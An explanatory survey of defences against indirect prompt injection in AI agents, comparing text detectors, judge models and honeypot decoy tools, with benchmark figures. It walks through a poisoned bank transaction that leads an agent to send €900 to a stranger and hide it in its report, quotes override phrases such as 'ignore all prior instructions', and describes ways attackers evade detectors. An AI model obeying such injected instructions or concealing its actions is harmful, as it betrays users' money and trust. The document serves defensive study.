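# Honeypot tools and taint tracking against indirect prompt injection in AI agents, compared with text-based detection

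## How indirect prompt injection works and where a defence can observe it

In an indirect prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads while doing a user's task, and the agent carries them out as if the user had given them. An AI agent is a large language model with access to software functions, or tools, that let it search a mailbox, open a web page or move money. The attacker needs no direct contact with the agent and can plant the instructions by sending an e-mail, editing a web page or uploading a file that an agent will read later.

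A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction produces a bad sentence, but an agent with tools may delete a record or send a payment using the user's own permissions. For that reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of authorisation. Defenders have tried to catch attacks at different points in the agent's work by checking incoming text for signs of an attack, planting decoy tools that no legitimate task should call, and tracking which data came from untrusted sources.

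### The agent loop and a poisoned bank transaction

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop. The user sends a query q, and the agent A responds with a first tool call, t₀ = A(q). Software around the model runs the call in the outside environment and returns the result, o₀, to the model as text. The model then produces the next call, and the loop continues with tᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁) until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on rounds. The agent keeps its state between rounds, so anything it has read can affect any later call.

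Take a banking agent with four tools: `get_transactions`, `read_file`, `send_money` and `update_password`. A customer asks it to review the past month's transactions and pay the invoice in a file. The run might go like this:

1. The agent calls `get_transactions`, and the bank returns thirty rows. One row is a payment of one cent from a stranger. Its description field contains a message, supposedly from the account holder, asking the agent to send €900 to another account before it pays the invoice.
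2. The model reads that row along with the other twenty-nine.
3. It calls `send_money` with the stranger's account number and the amount of €900.
4. It opens the invoice, pays it, and tells the customer that everything is in order.

Anyone who can send the customer a cent can write in that field. The cheerful last message is realistic too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required participants to trigger the harmful action and also keep every trace of it out of the agent's final answer, which they did thousands of times.

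A model can obey a command in a transaction description because the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's request, the tool list and the thirty rows all reach it in one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data in that stream. Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input goes in. This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can separate code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, Narisetty and colleagues argue, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can put delimiters around tool results, or train a model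 to rank the user above a web page. Both make the model more likely to ignore injected instructions, but no software rule forces it to.

### Three places to look

A defender can observe three things in the poisoned run. The earliest is the text itself. Between steps 1 and 2, a text-based detector (a pattern matcher, classifier or judge model) can scan the thirty rows before the model acts on them. The detector has to decide from wording alone whether a description is an instruction or a remark.

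A defence can next observe which tool the agent picks. If the injection had asked for a password change, the call to `update_password` would have stood out, since neither reviewing transactions nor paying an invoice requires it. A honeypot tool gives a clearer signal because it is a decoy that no legitimate task should call. This check would miss the €900 transfer, however, because it uses `send_money`, which the customer's task also needs. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

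A defence can detect the fraudulent transfer by checking where its arguments came from. The account number came from a field that a stranger wrote, and taint tracking would mark it as outside data and carry that mark from the transaction list to the payment. But the correct account number also comes from outside, because a supplier wrote the invoice. A rule that bars all outside data from payments would block the invoice payment as well as the fraud.

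Some attacks involve no suspicious tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the agent recommend that hotel. The user gets a bad answer, but the sequence of tool calls looks normal.

### What the attacker controls and knows

In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, the defender trusts the system prompt and the user's direct request. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. The attacker controls at least one of those channels but cannot change the model's weights or the code that enforces the defence. In the banking example, the stranger controls one description field.

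Treating the user's request as trusted is a simplification. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the chat, any instructions in it carry the user's authority, and every later check wrongly treats them as trusted.

Researchers disagree more about what the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and designs the injection against it. For their main tests, Ji and colleagues assume an outsider who knows nothing about the agent and uses a fixed template, which they consider the most practical attack on deployed systems. The competition's attackers saw the conversation so far and the exact call they had to trigger, but not the full tool definitions. For text detectors, Munirathinam (2026) assumes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the attacker has the source code and the alarm thresholds but not the secrets specific to each installation.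 A low success rate for uninformed attackers is little evidence of how well a defence would stop informed ones, so every reported rate should appear with its assumption about what the attacker knows.

### The measures

Suppose a team tests a defence on 1,000 runs with an injection and 1,000 harmless runs, and lets every run continue after an alarm so it can see what the agent does.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
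|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 200 of 1,000 attacked runs: 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless runs that raise an alarm | 30 of 1,000 harmless runs: 3% |
| Recall | Share of all attack attempts that raise an alarm | 700 of 1,000 attacked runs: 70% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real attacks | 700 of 730 alarms: 95.9% |
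| Conditional detection rate | Share of successful attacks that raise an alarm | 120 of 200 successful attacks: 60% |
| Utility | Share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence on | 850 of 1,000 tasks: 85% |

Recall is misleadingly high in this example because 580 of the 700 alarms were for injections that the model ignored anyway. The detector missed 80 successful attacks.

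Precision is even more misleading, because it depends on how common attacks are. Half the test runs contained an attack. If only one run in 1,000 does, then 100,000 runs contain 100 attacks, and the same detector raises 70 correct alarms and 2,997 false ones. Its precision drops from 95.9% to 2.3%.

### AgentDojo

Many published defences report their results on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four applications whose contents change as the agent acts. Each application has user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill from a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The office workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, the Slack messaging suite 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank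 16 and 9. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application, which gives 629 security cases from 97 user tasks.

Ordinary code scores each run. One function checks the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task succeeded, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report utility without attacks, utility under attack (the user's task is completed with no adversarial side effects), and the attack success rate.

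The best-known attack in the set poses as an important message from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. Against GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, probably because attackers control much of what its tools return. An injection that needed two unrelated actions in the travel suite never succeeded. Small changes in wording made a large difference. A version that addressed the model and the user in general terms worked in 45.8% of cases, and calling the user by the wrong name cut that to 23.2%.

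AgentDojo has grown since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task pairs, so two AgentDojo percentages may be based on different sets of cases.

### How often current models follow injections

Several recent models rarely carry out the attacker's goal under AgentDojo's standard attack. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers 11 open-weight models in the company's own agent software, with 949 attacked runs for each. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out the attacker's goal. Reflection's own model, Beam, did so in 3.1% of runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 32.5% and Inkling 1T in 43.4%. Adding a short policy to the prompt, telling the agent to treat tool output as data, reduced Inkling's rate to 1.1%. A low rate can be misleading, however, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's 1.2% is partly due to the agent completing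 only 60.8% of its tasks even without an attack.

Every run in that comparison used the same fixed message, and Reflection AI warns that the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. The security firm Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. In the group of tests that included indirect injection, single attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

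Tests from outside the model developers give higher figures, but they include many older and smaller models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise when scored by a judge model, and 15.4% when the same runs were scored by rule-based checks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests injections against models that generate compliance documents. Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 55.8%. Direct attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, so its average comes from other kinds of payload. Success in this test means a corrupted document, so the percentages do not carry over to tool calls such as unauthorised payments.

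Testing a single attempt also understates the risk, since an attacker can usually try again. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. It uses 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen because they transferred well between models. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from VentureBeat, which took them from that model's system card. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides an older comparison.

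| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63.0% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | Anthropic |
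| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | Anthropic |

Only the last three rows share a test, and even there Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran its rivals' models through public services that may have had some. The setting matters as much as the model. Injections often succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted injection in all 129 browser scenarios. That is an improvement, but 129 scenarios cannot show that the success rate is zero everywhere.

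If attempts were independent, each with probability p of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, that formula gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts is far lower, at 63.0%, most likely because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few. A weak model follows the formula more closely. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), attempts against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters were close to independent, and estimated success reached 86.1% after 3 attempts and 99.6% after 10.

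Human attackers also seem to keep finding attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in a competition, and successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts until it closed. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some researchers now account for persistence when they measure resistance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) counts a scenario as resistant only if none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds.

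In the banking example, each attempt costs the stranger one cent, so a hundred cost one euro. The stranger gets less feedback than a red-teamer, seeing little beyond whether money arrives. But the stranger can send the hundred payments to a hundred different customers, and will make a profit if just one customer's agent follows the injected instructions.

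## Pattern matchers and classifiers that read the incoming text

A text-based detector scores each tool result before the agent reads it, and drops or cleans the text if the score is too high. Installing one requires no change to the agent or its model, so it is the easiest defence to try, which is probably why so many exist.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a template for strings of characters. The pattern `ignore (all )?(previous|prior) instructions` matches exactly four phrases, one of which is "ignore all prior instructions". A detector checks each tool result against a long list of such patterns and raises an alarm if one matches. This takes very little computing time, and the operator can see which pattern matched. But patterns match wording rather than meaning, so this one misses "Disregard the earlier guidance" and the same command in another language.

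Munirathinam tested the 26 regular-expression detectors in prompt-shield, his open-source detection library, on three collections of attacks that he had not used to design or tune them. He switched off the library's newer detectors and its machine-learning classifier. The collections were Open-Prompt-Injection, a 2024 set of attack templates by Yupei Liu and colleagues; attacks from Garak, Nvidia's vulnerability scanner; and InjecAgent, a set of tool responses that contain an attacker's instruction.

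| Collection | Attacks | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Garak, two groups of probes | 5,968 | 3,294 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 1,796 | 85.2% |

Detection rates depended more on the type of attack than on the collection it came from. The patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides, which tell the model to drop its earlier instructions, and about 99% of data-theft attempts, which tend to contain a web address or an account identifier. They caught only about 37% of subtle injections, which have no override phrase and read like a legitimate request. InjecAgent's overall rate was high because of its mix of cases. The patterns caught 38.8% of its injections that asked for a harmful action without an added override phrase.

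Munirathinam calls this a structural ceiling on pattern matching. That seems too strong for an average over test groups that range from 11.7% to 75.4%, though the gap between subtle and explicit attacks is hard to dispute. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since he checked only eight clean prompts, none of which raised one.

The same patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge, but only 1 of 60 in a dataset from the company deepset. LLMail-Inject consists mostly of direct attempts to override the agent's instructions, while deepset's attacks are mostly paraphrases, so a vendor could accurately report a very high or very low detection rate depending on which dataset it used.

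### Alignment against known attack phrases

Munirathinam's detector compares the words of incoming text with 187 stored attack phrases. It uses Smith–Waterman, an algorithm biologists use to find the best-matching stretches of two gene sequences, allowing for mutations, insertions and deletions. The detector also stores 15 groups of synonyms. An exact word match adds 3 points, a synonym from the same group adds 2, and a mismatched word or a gap subtracts 1.

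Suppose a tool result contains "please disregard all of the prior instructions", and the detector compares it with the stored phrase "ignore all previous instructions":

| Stored phrase | Incoming text | Points |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | disregard | +2 |
| all | all | +3 |
| (gap) | of | −1 |
| (gap) | the | −1 |
| previous | prior | +2 |
| instructions | instructions | +3 |

The total is 8. "Please" does not lower it, because the algorithm scores only the best-matching stretch. A perfect match of four words would score 12, and 8 divided by 12 is 0.67. Normalised this way, the score exceeds the detector's threshold of 0.6, so the detector flags a phrase that the pattern above would have missed.

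Harmless sentences can score as high as attacks. Munirathinam gives the example of a request to "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration". If the database held the phrase "show me your instructions", that request would score 3 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 8 points, the same as the attack. He plans to raise the threshold to 0.63 and give less weight to the synonym group around "show" and "reveal". The higher threshold would not separate this request from the attack.

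His measurements show the same trade-off. Adding alignment raised the number of attacks caught on deepset from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false positives on the 56 harmless samples. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain typical attack words, false positives rose from 3 (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%). On task descriptions from AgentDojo, the relevant test for agent developers, alignment was hardly an improvement. It caught one more attacker's goal (18 of 35, up from 17) but flagged three more ordinary user tasks (14 of 97, up from 11).

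Munirathinam then generated 50 business documents from templates and hid an injection, written in the same office tone as the surrounding text, in 30 of them. He ran the patterns and the alignment detector together with a stylometric detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style. Together they caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 86%. They caught all 18 attempts at data theft, role changes and tool misuse, but only 3 of 6 overrides and 1 of 6 requests for the system prompt.

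The stylometric detector on its own caught none of the 30. Paired with the patterns, it had earlier scored perfectly on a synthetic benchmark that Munirathinam built knowing what the detector measured. He reports both results, and the second is a good reason to discount perfect scores on tests that developers build for their own detectors.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and over-defence

A classifier learns from examples to tell attacks from harmless text. Developers usually start with a small language model such as DeBERTa and train it further on thousands of texts labelled "injection" or "benign". The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm, typically 0.5. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's DeBERTa model and the academic project PIGuard all work this way.

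A trained classifier can catch paraphrases for which nobody has written a pattern, but it also learns shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes how ProtectAI's model flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, because it put nearly all its weight on the word "ignore". The paper uses the term "over-defence" for this tendency to react to words common in attacks even when the sentence is harmless.

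Li and Liu built NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human raters removed words that had no real connection with injection. GPT-4o-mini then generated 339 harmless sentences, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words. None of the four open-source detectors they tested exceeded 60% accuracy, which means each wrongly flagged at least 40% of the sentences. A detector that flagged nothing would score 100%, so a NotInject score means little without a detection rate.

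PIGuard, which Li and Liu first released as InjecGuard, is meant to remove these shortcuts. After training the classifier on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections, the developers feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. The developers then use GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and retrain the classifier with the sentences added. Its accuracy averaged more than 83% across harmless texts, attacks and NotInject.

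### The same classifiers on tool results

NotInject consists of sentences that a person might type, but an agent's detector mostly reads records, lists and confirmation messages. Good results on typed sentences do little to predict good results on this kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents' tools return. Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo task and ran it without a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean one. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and added BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in e-mails, tables and answers to coding questions.

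The first two columns of figures below use each detector's default threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
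| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was built to avoid false alarms, yet it gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. The share of tasks blocked is higher than the share of tool results flagged because one alarm is enough to stop a task, and an AgentDojo task averages about 3.5 tool results. If each result has a 30% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³·⁵, or about 71%, which is close to what Liu measured for ProtectAI's model.

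*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar false alarm rate for ProtectAI's model on AgentDojo, where it flagged 28.4% of clean tool results. It also caught 78.0% of contaminated ones, compared with 0.5% in Liu's test. The threshold explains most of the difference. At its default setting, the model catches most attacks but also blocks most tasks. When Liu tightened the threshold until false alarms were tolerable, the model caught almost no attacks.

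Training data explains much of the ranking. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% on that benchmark is close to a score on familiar material, even though Liu tested it only with attack strings absent from the set. PIGuard was also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside product names in τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an instruction's wording did not help once the surrounding text changed. Liu searched the main sources of training data for Horizon-Labs' detector and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on injections inside documents and tool responses.

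Liu's results are the most useful evidence available for choosing a detector today, and they are more encouraging than the older classifiers' reputation suggests. A 2026 detector can catch most standard attacks in simulated tool results with almost no false alarms. However, the attacks were all fixed templates, and Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless data he used for testing, which makes every detector look better than it is. He describes his detection rates as upper bounds.

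Tests with running agents confirm that the older classifiers also interfere with ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) put several filters in front of agents built on different models. PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to 0.0% on every model. But even with no attack present, PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier each cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they kept agents from reading tool results they needed.

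### A second model as judge

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. PromptArmor does this in three steps:

1. It sends each tool result to a judge model and asks whether the text contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the judge copies out the injected words.
3. Ordinary code finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent receives the rest.

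Deleting only the injection lets the user's task continue. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which had a false positive rate of 0.56% and missed 0.13% of contaminated results. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero. Under attack, the agent completed 72.0% of user tasks with the defence and 64.3% without it.

Weaker judges do much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of contaminated results. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions cut that to 15.7% but raised false positives to 11.2%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 62.6% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, it instead missed 75.7% of attacks. Liu's two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best small classifiers.

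Narisetty and colleagues point out that a judge is itself a language model, so an injection can target it too. Tests by Shi and colleagues partly address this concern. GPT-4.1 often obeyed injections when it was the agent, but recognised nearly all of them when its only task was to detect them. However, the four attacks they tested were standard AgentDojo templates with openings such as "ignore the previous instructions", which a capable model should be able to spot.

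Ji and colleagues tested a different judge, the component of Meta's LlamaFirewall that checks whether an agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It reduced average attack success from 15.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, but only from 31.0% to 13.8% on Agent Security Bench. The attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench resemble ones the user might want, so using them is a smaller departure from the task and gives the judge less evidence of an attack.

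Known-answer detection gives a checking model some data together with an instruction to output a secret key. If the model doesn't output the key, something in the data has probably hijacked it. DataSentinel, the best-known version, trains the checking model to be easier to hijack, so that it reacts to injections that a more resistant model would ignore. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, DataSentinel flagged 0.1% of clean results but missed 48.8% of contaminated ones.

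### Injections worded as ordinary requests

All these methods depend on the attack leaving some trace in the text, whether a known phrase, a change of style or a sentence that seems out of place, but some attacks leave none. A supplier's invoice asks the reader to pay a certain amount into a certain account, and so does a forged one. The two may differ only in the account number, which doesn't show whose account it is. To tell them apart, a detector would need to know who wrote the text and what the user wanted. A detector that sees only the text will either block the real invoice or pass the forged one.

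Telling the detector what the user wanted helps when the request is specific. If a customer asks for a list of recent transactions, any instruction to make a payment is suspicious. But in one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a TODO list at a web address, so any task on that page is, in a sense, something the user requested. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Attacks tailored to agents protected by PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the choice of action depended on what the agent read.

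Liu found that detectors have a related blind spot on BIPIA, where some injections ask the model to perform a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these injections. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. Detectors that have learned to recognise danger miss these injections because the text contains no threats or attempts at theft.

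Better training will help classifiers detect injections that are merely unfamiliar, but it seems unlikely to help with text that a legitimate sender might have written word for word.

### Results against attackers who know the defence

The figures so far mostly come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Attackers who adapt to the defence do much better. Narisetty and colleagues summarise a study by Nasr and colleagues (2025) of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. Adaptive attacks also defeated known-answer detectors, and human red-teamers reached a 100% success rate. Munirathinam reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) broke all eight indirect-injection defences they examined, with success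 rates above 50%. Both studies included defences other than text detectors, so the totals describe the wider family of defences that act on the text or the model.

Munirathinam also attacked his own alignment detector. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary override attacks and none of 20 rewritten by someone who had read its published synonym table. Twenty attempts are too few to show that the detector always fails against such rewrites, but he sensibly concludes that no one should rely on it alone.

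PromptArmor held up better when Shi and colleagues tested agents using it against an automated attack generator. The best resulting attacks succeeded in 0.34% of cases, compared with 37.0% on undefended agents. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one generator, run by the defence's own developers. Ji and colleagues designed an attack to exploit errors of judgement by the models that do the checking, and it raised attack success rates nearly fivefold against some of the frameworks they studied.

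Ma and colleagues tested a more limited attacker, which may be closer to real conditions than one with the source code and unlimited attempts. The attacker did not know which defence was running and learned only how often each version of an injection worked, over six rounds of revision. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, these revisions raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% with PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% with ProtectAI's classifier, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The filters still stopped a good share of attacks, but PIGuard stopped far fewer than its perfect score on the standard attack had suggested. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same procedure raised the success rate with PIGuard only to 4.6%, so the results also depend considerably on the choice of agent.

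### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of text detection can accept all of this and still recommend it, because detectors act before the agent has done any harm, they add little overhead, and several together should be harder to beat than one. Narisetty and colleagues argue that no text filter can guarantee safety, but they agree that filters are useful as one layer among several.

Text detection has the advantage of acting early, though a check on the tool call also comes before the harm. It can add some protection against injections that never lead to a suspicious tool call, such as the hotel listing that makes an agent recommend the hotel, but results are mixed. On BIPIA injections that only change how the model answers, a small detector called Sheltron caught 87% in Liu's test, while a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B caught 1%. Liu's prompt asked the judge about actions, which may partly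 explain its low score.

Pattern matchers and small classifiers take little computing time, but a judge needs another model call for every tool result. Failed tasks are a bigger drawback than computing time. Horizon-Labs' detector blocked no AgentDojo tasks, while ProtectAI's blocked more than two thirds. Ji and colleagues found false positive rates of about 10% for most of the inspection-based defences they measured.

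The evidence for combining detectors is weaker than it looks. Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks to evade his stylometric detector, which caught none of them. The complete prompt-shield engine caught all 20, but its machine-learning classifier flagged every one, so the classifier alone would have done as well. The other detectors did provide some backup, since patterns and alignment caught 14 with the classifier switched off. However, the attacks were written to evade only the stylometric detector. The test therefore shows what happens when a single layer fails, but provides little evidence about an attacker who tries to evade them all.

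Combining detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. If two detectors each miss 30% of attacks independently, both miss only 9%. Misses are not independent when injections are worded as ordinary requests, because the text gives none of the detectors evidence of an attack. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless tool results would together flag 4.9%, and with 3.5 results per task they would interrupt about 16% of tasks.

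It is more promising to combine a text detector with a defense that uses information the attacker cannot read in the source code. Prompt-shield includes a decoy-tool detector and a tracker that detects repeated near-misses from the same sender. In a test of the tracker, ten inputs from one sender scored 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7, and passed. The eleventh scored 0.63 but was blocked because the tracker had lowered the threshold for that sender. An input with the same score from a different sender still passed. The tracker partly addresses attackers who keep trying, but so far the only evidence is a single software test. Munirathinam has postponed the attack on all the layers at once, with 100 pairs of inputs for each, to a later version.

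## How a honeypot tool is built and what a call to it proves

With a honeypot tool, the defender watches for calls to a decoy tool, so detection doesn't depend on how the injection is worded. A forged invoice in flawless office prose can get past every text detector, but if it gets the agent to call a decoy named `export_all_user_data`, the defender finds out.

### From fake servers to fake functions

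Network defenders have set up fake machines since the early 2000s. *Honeypots for AI Agents* explains that any contact with one justifies an alert, because nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it. Honeytokens apply the same principle to data. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising them as fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest proposed decoy passwords, which trigger an alert if a thief cracks a stolen password file and tries one. The online service Canarytokens now offers documents and web addresses that silently trigger an alert when opened.

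The software company WunderGraph built an early decoy function for language models, soon after OpenAI let developers attach functions to a prompt. In *Preventing prompt injections with Honeypot functions*, Neuse describes a service that takes a country's name and returns the weather in its capital. An attacker could enter an instruction to load a web address instead of a country's name. WunderGraph's code first gives the input to a separate agent with a trap function attached. If that agent tries to call a function, the code rejects the input before it reaches the real agent. This resembles known-answer detection, which also exposes a disposable model to the text. But Neuse screens what users type, not what tools return, and his only evidence against false alarms is one harmless input, "Germany".

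The security firm CyberArk also aimed its decoys at suspicious prompts. Niv Rabin, its principal software architect, explains in InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026) that the decoys' descriptions are meant to match requests such as attempts to probe the system's internals or extract its prompt. For outside data, his team relied on a judge model instead.

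Two open-source projects put decoy tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* shows how to write the decoys by hand, while HoneyMCP adds them to an existing server with one line of code. HoneyMCP divides its decoys into "get" tools, which seem to offer secrets, and "set" tools, which seem to change something, and treats only calls to "set" tools as indirect prompt injection. That rule is hard to defend, because an injection can just as easily ask for secrets. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) goes further by testing decoys against injections hidden in tool results.

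### Traps for other people's agents

Much of the research on honeypots and AI addresses the different problem of catching attackers' own agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put a fake server on the public internet for about three months and planted prompt injections in it to expose AI visitors. They logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified 8 possible AI agents. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, present CHeaT, a program that inserts traps and honeytokens into a network's files and services. They report that their defences protected all 11 hacking-practice machines they tested. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy web service that offers to help a visiting agent with its objectives and raises an alert when the agent accepts.

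These results provide little evidence about decoys that protect an agent. An intruder's agent is hostile from the start, and almost nobody else has a reason to visit a fake server. But the user's own agent does legitimate work alongside its decoys, so it has far more chances to touch one without being hijacked. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that even for traps against attackers, few studies compare the system with an equally hardened one that has no decoys.

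In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds a fake server as a decoy to the configuration file of a developer's agent, where an intruder on the machine would find it. The developer's agent reads the same file, so unless the developer excludes the decoy, the agent connects to it at the start of every session and sets off the alarm. Zeltser therefore distinguishes reading the list of tools from calling one of them. For a decoy inside the agent's own tool list, only the call is informative, because the model receives the whole list before it does anything.

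### One decoy, part by part

Beelzebub's sample configuration includes a decoy that would fit the banking agent from the first section.

| Part | Beelzebub's example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `tool:user-account-manager` | Identifies the tool to the model and the monitor |
| Description | Looks up and changes account details; needs administrator rights | Makes the tool a good match for an attacker's request |
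| Parameters | A user ID, and an action: get details, reset password or deactivate account | Record what the agent was trying to do |
| Return value | A fixed success message with an invented administrator's e-mail address | Causes no change, whatever the arguments |

Suppose the stranger's transaction description asks for a password reset:

1. The agent reads the description along with the other rows.
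2. The model looks for a tool that fits the request. It may pick the decoy, or it may pick the real `update_password`, in which case the decoy contributes nothing.
3. If it picks the decoy, the call goes to a monitor, which is ordinary code between the model and the tools. The monitor compares the tool's name with a list of decoys.
4. The monitor records the call, returns the fixed result and raises the alarm.

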